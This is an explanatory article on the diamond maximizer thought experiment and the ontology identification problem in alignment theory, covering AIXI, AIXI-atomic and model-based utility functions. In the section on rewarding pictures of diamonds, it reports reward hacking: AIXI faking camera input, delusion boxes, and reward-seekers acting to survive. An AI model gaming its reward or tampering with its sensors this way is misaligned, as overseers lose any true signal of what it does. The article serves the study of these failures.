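# Ontology identification and the diamond maximizer thought experiment

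## The diamond maximizer and the problem it isolates

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to build artificial agents that pursue the goals their designers intended. The task is to specify a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe into diamond as physics allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the thought experiment in April 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

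The hard part of building a diamond maximizer is writing the rule that tells it which outcomes contain more diamond. Given that rule, a program with unlimited computing power that could predict the consequences of its actions could work out for itself how to find, move and press carbon. But somebody has to write the rule in advance, without knowing how the program will come to represent the things around it, or whether physicists will revise today's account of what diamond consists of.

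### The goal

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, starts the definition from the nucleus. A carbon atom is any nucleus that contains six protons and any number of neutrons, with the strong force holding them together. The atom counts as diamond for as long as it has covalent bonds, which are bonds of shared electrons, to exactly four other carbon atoms. The score of a whole history of the universe is the total time that all carbon atoms spend in this condition:

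U = Σᵢ ∫ bᵢ(τ) dτ

Here i runs over the carbon atoms, τ is time along the path of atom i, and bᵢ(τ) is 1 while that atom has its four carbon neighbors and 0 otherwise. A million atoms that stay bonded this way for two years score the same as two million that do so for one. Time is measured along each atom's path because, under relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about how long a diamond lasted but agree on what a clock traveling with it would show. A diamond flying past at 80 percent of the speed of light scores six years for every ten that pass on the ground.

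Yudkowsky leaves details such as what counts as a bond in quantum mechanics to the reader. He writes that any crisp rule will do, as long as its highest score does not go to something nobody would call diamond. Whether the four-bond rule is as crisp as it looks is open to dispute. The first version of the article contained an error of the kind he warns about. It required three carbon neighbors, and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked in the comments whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbors make graphite, so an agent following that version would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

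The paperclip maximizer was already a stock example in writing on alignment, and Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives that agent a goal of the same form, the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts. But a paperclip is hard to define, and an agent scored by the number of clips has reason to make them as small as the definition permits, even too small to hold paper. Counting atoms removes that incentive. According to an early draft of the diamond article, preserved in the edit history on the discussion forum LessWrong, diamonds were chosen because they are easier to define exactly than paperclips.

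The example was a few months older than the article. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a technical report that MIRI announced on January 22 (*New report*, 2015), imagined scoring an agent by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four others, integrated over time. Soares wanted a way to grade agents from outside, and Yudkowsky later turned the same quantity into a task for a programmer.

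### Agents, models and what a goal refers to

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A utility function, such as the formula above, expresses the goal by giving each possible outcome a number. Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares actions by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the program can send its machines to a nearby asteroid, which will certainly yield 100 units of diamond, or to a distant one, which will yield 300 units with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The distant trip has an expected utility of 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 0 = 120, compared with 100 for the nearby one, so the program chooses the distant trip even though it will probably yield nothing.

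The probabilities have to come from somewhere. An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict what will happen, including what its own actions will cause. Usually the agent entertains many rival accounts of how the world works, each of them a hypothesis, and its prior is the probability it gives to each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. Formal work tends to favor simple hypotheses. Soares treats each one as a computer program and gives a program that takes n bits to specify a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that a 20-bit hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a 10-bit one. Observations then eliminate the programs that predicted wrongly, and the survivors divide the probability among themselves. (AIXI, the best-known ideal agent of this type, uses such a prior but maximizes a reward signal arriving at its sensors.)

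An ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations from which a world model is built. One model of an airplane might contain wings and a fuselage while another contains only atoms, and the two might predict the same flight. The difference hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a great deal for a goal. An agent has access to the future only through its model, so it must apply its utility function to outcomes as the model represents them. A rule that counts carbon atoms gives a sensible number only if it can be applied to whatever represents carbon atoms in the model.

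Ontology identification is the problem of locating the things a goal is about inside a world model whose form nobody knew in advance. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda at the time, pose it as two technical questions. Given a goal specified in one ontology, and a world model, how can one identify the goal's ontology in the model? And which kinds of world model make this possible? They also use diamond as their example. The goal is defined in terms of atoms, while the model may be an arbitrary program together with a record of inputs and outputs.

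### What the set-up removes

The diamond maximizer removes two large difficulties. One is the complexity of what people want. A good future has a great many parts, and any rough description of it may score highest on some outcome the designer never considered. Graphite was a small example of such an outcome. These worries should in theory go away when the goal is a precisely defined material. If the problem is still extremely hard, then complex values cannot be the whole reason that alignment is hard. Yudkowsky gives this as the main use of the thought experiment.

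The other is computing power. Granting an unlimited supply has a precedent in the history of chess programs, which Soares and Fallenstein retell. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the moves in a game, unlike the steps in a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution, in which the machine searches the full tree of possible moves. No real computer could build that tree, but the description was valuable because it specified what practical programs were trying to approximate. A computer beat the world champion 47 years later. On Yudkowsky's account, nobody in 2015 could write down a program for making diamond even assuming unlimited computing power, just as nobody could for chess before Shannon.

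### What the full version keeps

In the full version of the thought experiment, the computer is vastly larger than anything our universe could hold. In *Unphysically large finite computer*, Yudkowsky guesses that clever engineering might get 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of this universe, whereas ten to the power of that number would require escaping proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. The computer is still a physical object inside the world that the agent is trying to fill with diamond, so the agent's actions can affect its processors.

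An agent in that position must reason about itself as part of the world. If its model leaves out its own hardware, it cannot foresee that dropping an anvil on that hardware would end its plans. This is called the anvil problem. The agent's size is also a problem. Soares describes an agent that considers only hypotheses whose programs run for at most t steps per turn. Evaluating all of these hypotheses takes the agent more than t steps, so a program for any world that contains the agent must also run for more than t steps. The agent therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of such obstacles, adds that an agent that is part of its world is made of parts that can be modified and can work against each other.

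The agent may also want to rewrite its own program or build subagents to do some of the work, and the new program or subagents must still pursue the diamond goal. Checking a smarter successor is difficult. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the parent could compute what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter in any way.

The agent must also deal with other agents, some of which may be good at predicting it. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent using ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and chooses betrayal, even though the two identical programs are bound to choose alike. Decision theorists call such situations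 Newcomblike problems. They also involve logical uncertainty, which means knowing exactly what a program is without knowing what it will output. Computing power alone does not remove this uncertainty, because two such agents cannot each finish simulating the other first.

### The unreflective version

Yudkowsky therefore defines a reduced problem, the unreflective diamond maximizer. The program now runs on a Cartesian hypercomputer. "Cartesian" alludes to Descartes's separation of mind from body. The computation takes place outside the world, with separate channels for sensor data and actions, and nothing in the world can damage or alter the machine. A "hypercomputer" is an imaginary machine that isn't limited even to finite computation. The universe contains nobody whose predictions of the agent could matter, so the Newcomblike problems disappear. The problems of anvils and successors disappear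 too.

Yudkowsky finds it plausible that ontology identification is the main remaining difficulty, though he doesn't prove that there are no others. The argument is by elimination. The agent has a crisp goal, all the computation it could use, a secure position and no rivals, but nobody knows how its utility function should determine the amount of diamond from its model of the world.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the article that the diamond maximizer was a good example to have at hand, but he doubted it was much easier than the problem people really care about. He also proposed a cleaner setting for the full version, a world full of hypercomputers that can answer questions about their own outputs, which would keep the self-reference but remove the limits on computation. If he is right, the diamond maximizer is less appealing as a stepping stone, because solving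 it would be nearly as hard as solving the real problem. But it would be a better illustration, because it would show that most of the difficulty remains after the complicated values are removed.

### Unknown territory and unknown map

Four years earlier, Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had posed the general problem of what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the ontology in which that goal is defined. His example was an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent then replaces its classical physics with a quantum model that may not include atoms. De Blanc proposed carrying the goal over by finding the closest structural match between the two models, and described his method as ad hoc.

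The diamond case lets us separate two difficulties that occur together in de Blanc's example. In a technical tutorial on LessWrong, Yudkowsky describes them as binding a goal to an unknown territory and binding it to an unknown map. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* calls them "unknown substrate" and "unknown representation."

The territory is the world itself. Suppose the programmer defines carbon as an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and defines protons as being made of quarks. There may be unknown particles beneath the quarks, in which case the definition stops at the wrong level. People have known about quantum fields for less than a century, which is a short time compared with the lifetime of the universe, over which the goal is supposed to remain stable. Yet it seems that a definition shouldn't need the most fundamental level, since chemists knew that diamond was carbon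 more than a century before anyone had heard of a proton. A formal version of whatever they relied on would be part of a solution.

The map, meaning the agent's model, would pose a problem even if physics were complete and correct. In the tutorial's example, a programmer looks inside the system and sees ones and zeros. She understands only the part that represents the webcam's pixels. So she holds up graphite, then carbon nanotubes, then a diamond, notes which internal parts respond, and concludes that she has found the concept of carbon. Then the system reorganizes its model to run more efficiently, and she no longer knows which parts represent carbon. For the goal to survive, the utility function would have to reattach itself to carbon after every such revision, without anyone to point it out.

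Solving one of these difficulties would not solve the other. An agent whose model labeled every carbon atom would still have no instructions for what to do when it learned that atoms have parts, and even if the model's physics were complete and true, the programmer would still see only ones and zeros. In practice the two difficulties will often occur together, because an agent can only take in a discovery about the world by changing its model. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats ontology identification as an umbrella term for many problems that vary in difficulty and call for different methods, including a broad group concerning granularity, or how finely a model divides up the world.

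Yudkowsky's tutorial begins with the territory problem because it is easier to explain formally than the map problem, though it probably seems more exotic. Someone building a diamond maximizer would probably encounter the map problem first. A realistic agent would have limited computing power and could not model everything atom by atom. It would think about wings when designing an airplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and its most efficient way of representing diamond would change long before it discovered any new physics.

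## Why predicting sensor data does not pick out diamonds

The problem of the unknown map is easiest to study in an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is such an agent, and its behavior follows from a single formula. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to a perfect rolling sphere, which is unrealistic but hard to do without when trying to understand more complicated cases. Since computing power is not a constraint for AIXI, the remaining task is to write the diamond goal into its formula.

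### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI sends its environment an action, such as a limb movement, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, along with a number called the reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take a sequence of actions as input and output the observations and rewards that would follow. AIXI gives an n-bit program the same starting weight as Soares does, 2⁻ⁿ, and drops the program after a wrong prediction. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life.

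Suppose AIXI is considering only three programs, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. The next camera image rules out the 10-bit program, so the other two now have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The 12-bit program predicts a reward of 3 for turning left and nothing for turning right, while the 13-bit program predicts nothing for left and 9 for right. Turning left has an expected reward of 2 and turning right has 3, so AIXI turns right.

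Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole procedure into one line. In the version below, the parentheses after each max and Σ show what it ranges over:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The current cycle is k, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program q, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The sum on the far right adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the inputs o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. The max and Σ signs alternate over the future cycles, with a max over the actions the agent could choose and a weighted sum over the environment's possible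 responses. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, but it does not earn the highest possible reward in every environment. It is also uncomputable, so alignment writers often use a bounded variant, AIXI-tl, which Yudkowsky describes as considering only programs shorter than l bits that finish within time t. That description better fits a preliminary construction in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) than the agent Hutter named AIXItl. In Hutter's AIXItl, each program of bounded length and running time proposes an action and estimates its own future reward. The agent considers only programs for which a proof of limited length shows that they never overestimate, and it takes the action proposed by the one with the highest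 estimate. This takes on the order of t · 2ˡ steps per cycle. Yudkowsky's simpler version is enough here, because both versions pursue reward.

AIXI can't be turned into a diamond maximizer just by replacing the rewards in the square bracket with an amount of diamond, because the only quantities available there are actions, observations and rewards. A program q enters the formula only through its length and its output. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI so that it can drop rewards and maximize any continuous utility function (roughly, one whose value is nearly settled by a long enough stretch of the agent's history). They hope this will help with alignment, where a designer may want to specify the goal directly. But their utility function still takes a history of actions and inputs as its argument, and that history doesn't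 list the diamonds in the world.

### Two programs and a wall

Two hypothetical programs each simulate a room with a camera. In the first, a thousand diamonds lie behind a wall that the agent can neither open nor see through. In the second, the space behind the wall is empty. The two programs produce identical camera data for every sequence of actions the agent could take.

No observation can rule out one program without ruling out the other. If the program with the empty space is 5 bits shorter, it starts out 32 times as probable, and that ratio never changes. Any function of actions and inputs gives the two programs the same score, because it receives the same arguments from both, whereas a count of diamonds should give 1,000 for one and 0 for the other.

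The difference can affect what the agent should do. Suppose one of its actions lights a furnace behind the wall, which would burn any diamonds there without changing the camera's view. A diamond maximizer should not light the furnace. A goal that covers the whole universe will mostly concern things that nobody will ever observe. For example, if the agent launches a machine that will turn a distant galaxy into diamond and never report back, all of that diamond still counts toward the goal.

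A utility function on histories can produce the right behavior if somebody already knows what the programs contain. If these two are the only programs left, the expected number of hidden diamonds is 1,000/33, or about 30, with the furnace off, and zero with it lit. A programmer could assign those two numbers to the two histories, and the agent would leave the furnace off. But she could calculate them only by looking inside the programs and finding a thousand diamonds in one of them. In Hutter's 2003 model, the agent and the environment are two machines, each with a work tape that the other cannot read, and the diamonds are on the environment's tape.

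Programs have no common format for what they represent, so reading the tape wouldn't be enough to find diamonds. One program might keep a list of atoms, each labeled with its atomic number and its neighbors. Another might store the values of quantum fields at the points of a grid, and a third might hold compressed data that it unpacks only when the camera turns toward the diamond. A rule that counts atoms labeled 6 with four neighbors labeled 6 would work on the first and return zero or nonsense on the others, even if all three described the same diamond. AIXI's prior favors short programs, whether or not a person could read them. Hutter says of AIXI's knowledge that "any *ontology* is implicit in these programs," which is enough for earning reward but leaves the diamond goal with nothing to refer to.

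The problem of identifying diamonds remains even without undecidability, the fact that no algorithm can answer certain questions about all programs, such as whether a given program will ever stop. AIXI-tl avoids that obstacle because it has a finite list of programs and a time limit for each. Hutter shows that the corresponding mixture of time-limited hypotheses is computable, in time that grows with 2ˡ · t. With unlimited computing power, a programmer could run every program to its limit and print out its memory at every step. She would then have a complete record of both rooms and still not know which patterns of ones and zeros stood for diamond.

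In an extreme case that Yudkowsky describes, one of the successful programs simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilization that has evolved there, and gives it a reason to predict the next bits of AIXI's camera data. The predictions are excellent because the civilization is so intelligent. To get a quantity of diamond out of this program, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts, and locate a concept resembling diamond. Even that would work only if someone there had already worked out how much diamond exists in AIXI's own world. The civilization may also own diamonds, and a search for anything with the structure of diamond could find those instead. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such a program is likely to win, but the example shows that accurate prediction guarantees little about what a program contains.

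A less exotic version of the worry appears in a comment on the LessWrong post *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility*. The commenter accepts that AIXI could have a utility function over the environment if the agent ran on a hypercomputer and the environment ran on an ordinary computer. But if the environment is at least as computationally complex as the agent, AIXI can predict better than any computable rival even though none of its hypotheses simulates the environment's true state. The utility function would then have no correct description of the world to evaluate. The unreflective diamond maximizer runs on a hypercomputer outside the world, so it can avoid this objection if its universe is computable, but it would still have to interpret the programs that serve as its hypotheses.

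### Rewarding pictures of diamonds

The programmer knows the format of the camera data, so she could write a test that recognizes pictures of diamonds and reward the agent for every image that passes. For some tasks, such as scoring points in Pac-Man, this kind of goal is all anyone wants. Hutter reports that a scaled-down approximation of AIXI learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker from rewards, without being told the rules.

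The goal is usually a result out in the world, which Arbital's *Environmental goals* calls an environmental goal. Its example is wanting an agent to put one apricot on a plate when the agent has only a video feed and a signal from a person pressing a button. Likewise, Yudkowsky (2016) notes in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* that when a teacher shows an AI strawberries, the AI receives a pattern of pixels that could also have come from something that isn't a strawberry.

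An agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds could dig for diamonds and hold them up to its camera, but hanging a photograph in front of the lens is easier and earns the same reward. Yudkowsky expects AIXI to build another machine that takes over the webcam and keeps showing it pictures of diamonds. Running AIXI on a Cartesian computer doesn't prevent this. Nothing in the world can alter the processor, but the camera is still part of the world, so the agent can manipulate it.

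Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this behavior in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. They considered four agents modeled on AIXI. One seeks reward, another a goal defined by observations, the third correct predictions, and the fourth knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent consistently avoids using the box, because it can learn little from observations it controls.

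Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent switches to the delusion box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects from behaving honestly and the maximum is 1. If honest digging would put diamonds in half the images, r̄ is 1/2 and the threshold is 2/3. The agent with a goal defined by observations switches at a lower probability, because its score halves with every step of delay. When the honest route takes ten steps longer than the fake one, a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, is enough. Ring and Orseau call these results arguments, not proofs, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists.

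Hutter had been less worried in 2003. He thought AIXI would probably refuse to hack its own reward because hacking was unlikely to help it survive, and he compared it to the many people who avoid hard drugs. That reasoning would restrain an agent whose deception put it in danger, but not one that made itself safe before using a photograph to fool its sensors. In a version where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, Ring and Orseau find that an ideal reward-seeker can behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Such an agent would have no reason to make diamonds.

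### Utility functions on a learned model

In response to these results, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. He gives his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and this belief satisfies him. Faking a video of happy dogs would not make the dogs in his model any happier.

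In Hibbard's formula, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

where q₀ is the most probable model given the history, and z is a possible history of that model's internal states. The term z is what AIXI's formula lacked. If z includes what lies behind the wall, then a utility function can count diamonds there.

Hibbard tried the idea on two toy environments. In one, three on-off variables run through a cycle of seven patterns, with a 1 percent chance of a random disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. Two on-off variables have only four patterns and can't account for a cycle of seven, so the agent infers that there must be a third. It leaves its observations alone, because overwriting them would hide the disruptions and make its guesses less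 accurate. In the other environment, the agent can see the target variable, and it averages 0.875 points per step if it leaves its observations alone, compared with 0.5 if it keeps overwriting them. Hibbard notes that the incentive to leave observations alone depends on chance, since an agent that had learned an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would have no further use for its sensors.

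A model-based utility function deals with fake pictures, but its object still has to be identified in the model. Hibbard distinguishes three cases according to what the designer knows about the environment. If she knows it completely, as in chess, she can program the model herself and write the utility function in its terms. If she knows nothing about it, she cannot define a model-based utility function at all. If she knows it in part but it is too complex to program in advance, like the physical world, she has to supply specifications, such as descriptions, images or mathematical definitions, and the agent must match them to structures in the model it learns.

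The diamond problem belongs to the middle case, since the programmer knows a lot about carbon. But if the hypotheses are arbitrary programs, her knowledge of the world tells her nothing about the form the model will take. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and says he will not discuss how it works. In his first toy environment, the specification is, in effect, "the variable that is not observed," which works because there is exactly one such variable. A model of the universe would have a huge number of them. Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in case it finds a match.

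A later summary of the proposal, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, acknowledges that it needs an accurate model. An agent with a bad one can fail in simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. For diamonds, even a perfectly accurate model would not be enough without the matching algorithm. Hibbard's examples make the matching easier by using models built from named variables instead of arbitrary programs, which was an early way of restricting the hypotheses. Yudkowsky's AIXI-atomic restricts them much further, to universes made of indivisible atoms, so that the programmer knows in advance how every hypothesis will represent carbon.

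## What happens when diamond is defined by atoms and the physics changes

The imagined programmers of AIXI-atomic know physics as it stood around 1910. They know that matter is made of atoms and that carbon is one kind of atom, but they know nothing about nuclear physics. In Yudkowsky's LessWrong tutorial, AIXI-atomic considers atomic universes with up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over as much as 10⁵⁰ light-years.

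All the simulations store their contents in the same format. Each atom is an object with a type number, followed by a list of the atoms it is covalently bonded to. Carbon's type number is 6, so a carbon atom inside a diamond appears as a 6 followed by a list of four other 6s. In methane, the carbon atom's list contains four hydrogen atoms. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists consist of exactly four other type-6 objects.

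Yudkowsky makes two allowances to get the agent running. First, he lets the programmers patch classical physics until the simulations reproduce everything anyone has observed by the time they switch the agent on. Classical physics needs patches because it fails even on familiar phenomena. For example, it predicts that a hot object radiates without limit at short wavelengths, an error known as the ultraviolet catastrophe. Second, because a list of atoms doesn't specify where the agent is or what its webcam will record, every simulated universe contains a single hypercomputer, and a fixed rule converts the simulated light falling on its webcam into predicted camera data. Arbital calls such rules bridging laws.

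AIXI-atomic can now rank its actions by the amount of diamond it expects from each:

V(a) = Σ_w P(w | data) · N(w, a)

Here w ranges over the atomic universes that fit the data so far, and N(w, a) is the number of carbon atoms bound in diamond that universe w will contain, up to some time limit, if the agent takes action a. Diamonds behind a wall count as much as those in front of the camera, because the function counts atoms in the simulated universe. As long as the evidence agrees with the physics of 1910, the agent does what its programmers intended.

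### A computer built from atoms

Suppose the agent then records uranium atoms splitting into barium and krypton. Its laws of physics treat atoms as indivisible, and it cannot revise those laws because every hypothesis it considers shares them. The hypotheses differ only in the arrangement of atoms.

The new data would fit a world in which a giant computer, built from classical atoms, simulates nuclear and quantum physics and shines the results into the agent's webcam. Yudkowsky expects this to be the simplest remaining hypothesis in which everything is made of classical atoms. It seems absurd to us only because we can instead believe that atoms have parts.

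A rough count of bits shows why the agent would come to favor the computer explanation. To treat the uranium result as a coincidence, the agent would have to write the surprising data into the hypothesis bit by bit, and each extra bit halves the hypothesis's weight. The computer explanation needs only a fixed number of extra bits to describe the machine and its program. If that number is 10,000, coincidence is the better explanation until 10,000 bits of unexplained data have come in. After 10,100 bits, which a webcam could deliver in well under a second, the computer is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as probable.

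The limit of 10¹⁰⁰ particles raises some doubt about this story. An exact quantum description of 333 particles with two states each takes 2³³³ numbers, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. A machine within that limit that stored one number per atom could not hold the exact state of a speck of dust. It could instead recompute the numbers whenever it needed them, which takes far more time but far less memory. It could also approximate, since it only has to get the camera data right. Yudkowsky qualifies his claim about the giant computer with "probably", which seems right.

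Under this hypothesis, everything we would call a diamond is a pattern in the computer's memory. The pattern doesn't consist of type-6 objects with four type-6 neighbors, so it adds nothing to the score. Carbon arranged this way in the outer universe, such as a seam of diamond in the rock under the computer, does count. AIXI-atomic will therefore choose its actions for their effects on the outer universe, which it can influence only through the computer. If someone built the computer, the agent might try to interest them in making diamonds. Yudkowsky writes only that the agent's behavior is not obvious.

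### Zero probability and constant utility

The problem remains even if the agent can believe in quantum physics and so does not need the giant computer to explain its observations. The tutorial considers a version of AIXI-atomic whose hypotheses include universes with other laws of physics, but whose utility function returns 0 for those universes because it finds no carbon atoms in them. This agent accepts the evidence for quantum physics but behaves exactly as the original does.

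The proof is short. Let A stand for the atomic universes and Q for all the others, and let the utility be some constant c throughout Q. The expected utility of an action a is

E[U | a] = P(Q) · c + P(A) · E[U | A, a]

The agent's actions cannot change which physics holds, so P(Q) and P(A) are the same whatever it does. P(Q) · c adds the same amount to every action's score, and P(A) multiplies the rest by the same positive number, so the ranking depends only on E[U | A, a], the action's expected utility if the universe is atomic. An agent that gives Q zero probability has P(A) = 1 and ranks its actions by the same quantity.

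New evidence doesn't make the two agents diverge. Each agent adjusts the weight of every atomic hypothesis according to how well that hypothesis predicted the observation, so the ratios among these weights are the same whether or not the agent also considers quantum hypotheses.

Suppose the evidence for quantum physics has become so strong that P(A) is only 10⁻¹², and take c to be 0. One action would make 10³⁰ real diamonds in our quantum universe and none in an atomic one. Its expected utility is

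(1 − 10⁻¹²) · 0 + 10⁻¹² · 0 = 0

Another action would make no real diamonds, but would make one diamond if the universe were atomic. Its expected utility is

(1 − 10⁻¹²) · 0 + 10⁻¹² · 1 = 10⁻¹²

The agent chooses the single diamond in a universe that it considers almost certainly unreal. Setting c to 1,000 would raise both scores by the same amount, just under 1,000. If the utility function could recognize real diamonds, the action that makes them would score about 10³⁰, roughly 10⁴² times the score of the other action.

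Stronger evidence would not help, because the single diamond would still have the higher score even if P(A) fell to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The two actions would tie only if P(A) were exactly zero, and then every other action would tie with them and the agent would have no preferences.

The example assumes that real diamonds are worth nothing in every atomic universe, which may be too strong. Consider an atomic universe in which the agent's surroundings are just what they seem, with ordinary type-6 carbon, while a smaller computer tampers only with the readings from nuclear experiments. The diamonds that the agent makes around itself count in full there. This hypothesis needs extra bits to specify where the tampering starts and stops. If it is 100 bits longer than the giant-computer hypothesis, 10³⁰ diamonds add about 10³⁰ · 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.8 to the agent's expected count, slightly less than one certain diamond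 in the giant computer's universe. If it is only 90 bits longer, they add about 800, and the agent makes real diamonds. It would be doing the right thing because of a false belief, and it might stop as it built reactors and studied stars, because the smaller computer would then have to fake more and more readings. The derivation determines which universes affect the agent's choices, but what it chooses depends on details like these.

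### Soares's version

The same failure appears in *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report that MIRI released on January 29, 2015. In its scenario, programmers who also have an atomic model of physics teach a system its goal through labeled examples. They label each example outcome with its number of carbon atoms bound to four others. To let the system use the labels, they inspect the structure of its first world model and hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in it.

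The system then develops a nuclear model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may now find no carbon atoms, so the system would be indifferent among all outcomes under the hypothesis it considers most likely. In Soares's words, its actions would "be dominated by the tiny remaining probabilities" that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

Soares's system can consider universes that aren't atomic, whereas AIXI-atomic can't and has to posit a giant computer to explain away evidence of protons. Soares's system learns the correct physics but still goes wrong, because its tool for finding atoms was built for the old model. This makes his version more worrying, since a designer could blame AIXI-atomic's failure on its narrow set of hypotheses. As the derivation above shows, widening that set would not have prevented the failure.

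Soares, who credited de Blanc with introducing the problem, suggested a direction for solving it. A system that infers a model of the world from its sensor data might use the same methods to infer what its training labels describe. When it found a better model, it could reinterpret the labeled examples. Soares thought this promising but not yet close to a formal proposal. Yudkowsky calls the missing step utility rebinding, and Arbital reports no candidate formula for it.

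### Is the physics of diamond already settled?

Unlike programmers in 1910, programmers today know that atoms are made of nuclei and electrons, and they could define diamond in those terms. If no future discovery would change our understanding of how carbon atoms bond, then AIXI-atomic's failure results from outdated physics and is no reason to worry about a diamond maximizer built now.

The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that the physics underlying everyday life is completely known at one level of description, the Core Theory. This theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity.

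Carroll's argument depends on how effective field theories work. Such a theory describes only what happens below a cutoff energy. Unknown particles or structures above the cutoff can affect events below it only by setting the theory's constants and by adding small corrections, which typically shrink with some power of the ratio between the event's energy and the cutoff. The cutoff therefore limits where the theory can be trusted, and once experiments have confirmed the theory within that range, later discoveries at higher energies should not overturn it there.

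Diamond lies far inside the trusted region. A carbon–carbon bond has an energy of about 3.6 electronvolts, and Carroll's cutoff is 10¹¹ electronvolts, about 28 billion times higher. A correction proportional to the square of the ratio of bond energy to cutoff would change the bond by about one part in 10²¹, so chemists will not need to revise their beliefs about diamond if quarks turn out to have parts.

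One detailed definition of this kind, proposed in a forum discussion, measures diamond in moles. It excludes atoms within a set number of bonds of a crystal's surface or a lattice defect, and it limits the share of carbon-14. It counts only the diamond in the region that the agent could have affected since its creation, and subtracts the amount that region would have held if the agent had shut down at once. The proposer admits that the specification may have bugs but expects only a finite number, which a crystallographer, a geologist and a jeweler could help find.

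A definition of diamond in terms of nuclei and electrons is very likely to remain true of the diamonds on Earth. This is a strong objection to the version of the worry that says nobody knows what diamond is until physics is finished.

### Knowing the physics is not the same as finding the diamond

Like AIXI's programs, a simulation of the Core Theory's quantum fields would not have carbon atoms marked in it. Everyday facts supervene on the fields, to use the term from Carroll's title, which means that two worlds with identical fields must contain the same amount of diamond. So there must be a function that takes a state of the fields and returns the amount of diamond, but someone still has to write it down.

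For the Core Theory, people could probably write a good approximation, since physicists and chemists already know how to get from fields to atoms and from atoms to crystals. The difficulty returns if the agent finds a deeper theory with an ontology that nobody has anticipated, which Carroll's argument allows for. The Core Theory would remain accurate for diamonds, much as Newton's mechanics remains accurate for thrown balls, but the basic objects in the agent's best hypotheses might include neither quantum fields nor nuclei. A function written for fields would then return nothing, and the agent would be in the same position as Soares's system after it discovered protons.

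The forum proposal's answer is that our knowledge of diamond forms such a dense network of facts, about carbon, crystals, optics, prices and much else, that only one mapping into any other ontology could fit it well. Its example is Newtonian physics, which is easy to find inside relativistic quantum theory because it is the limit for large, slow objects. But the people who found that limit had both theories written out in mathematics they understood. Nobody has shown that a best-fitting mapping is unique when one side is a program in an unknown format, or said how to measure the fit. A commenter in the same discussion accepted that the approach could increase the number of diamonds in familiar settings but doubted that it would carry over to unfamiliar ones. The doubtful step is the mapping, probably not the crystallography, and a more careful definition of diamond doesn't provide that mapping.

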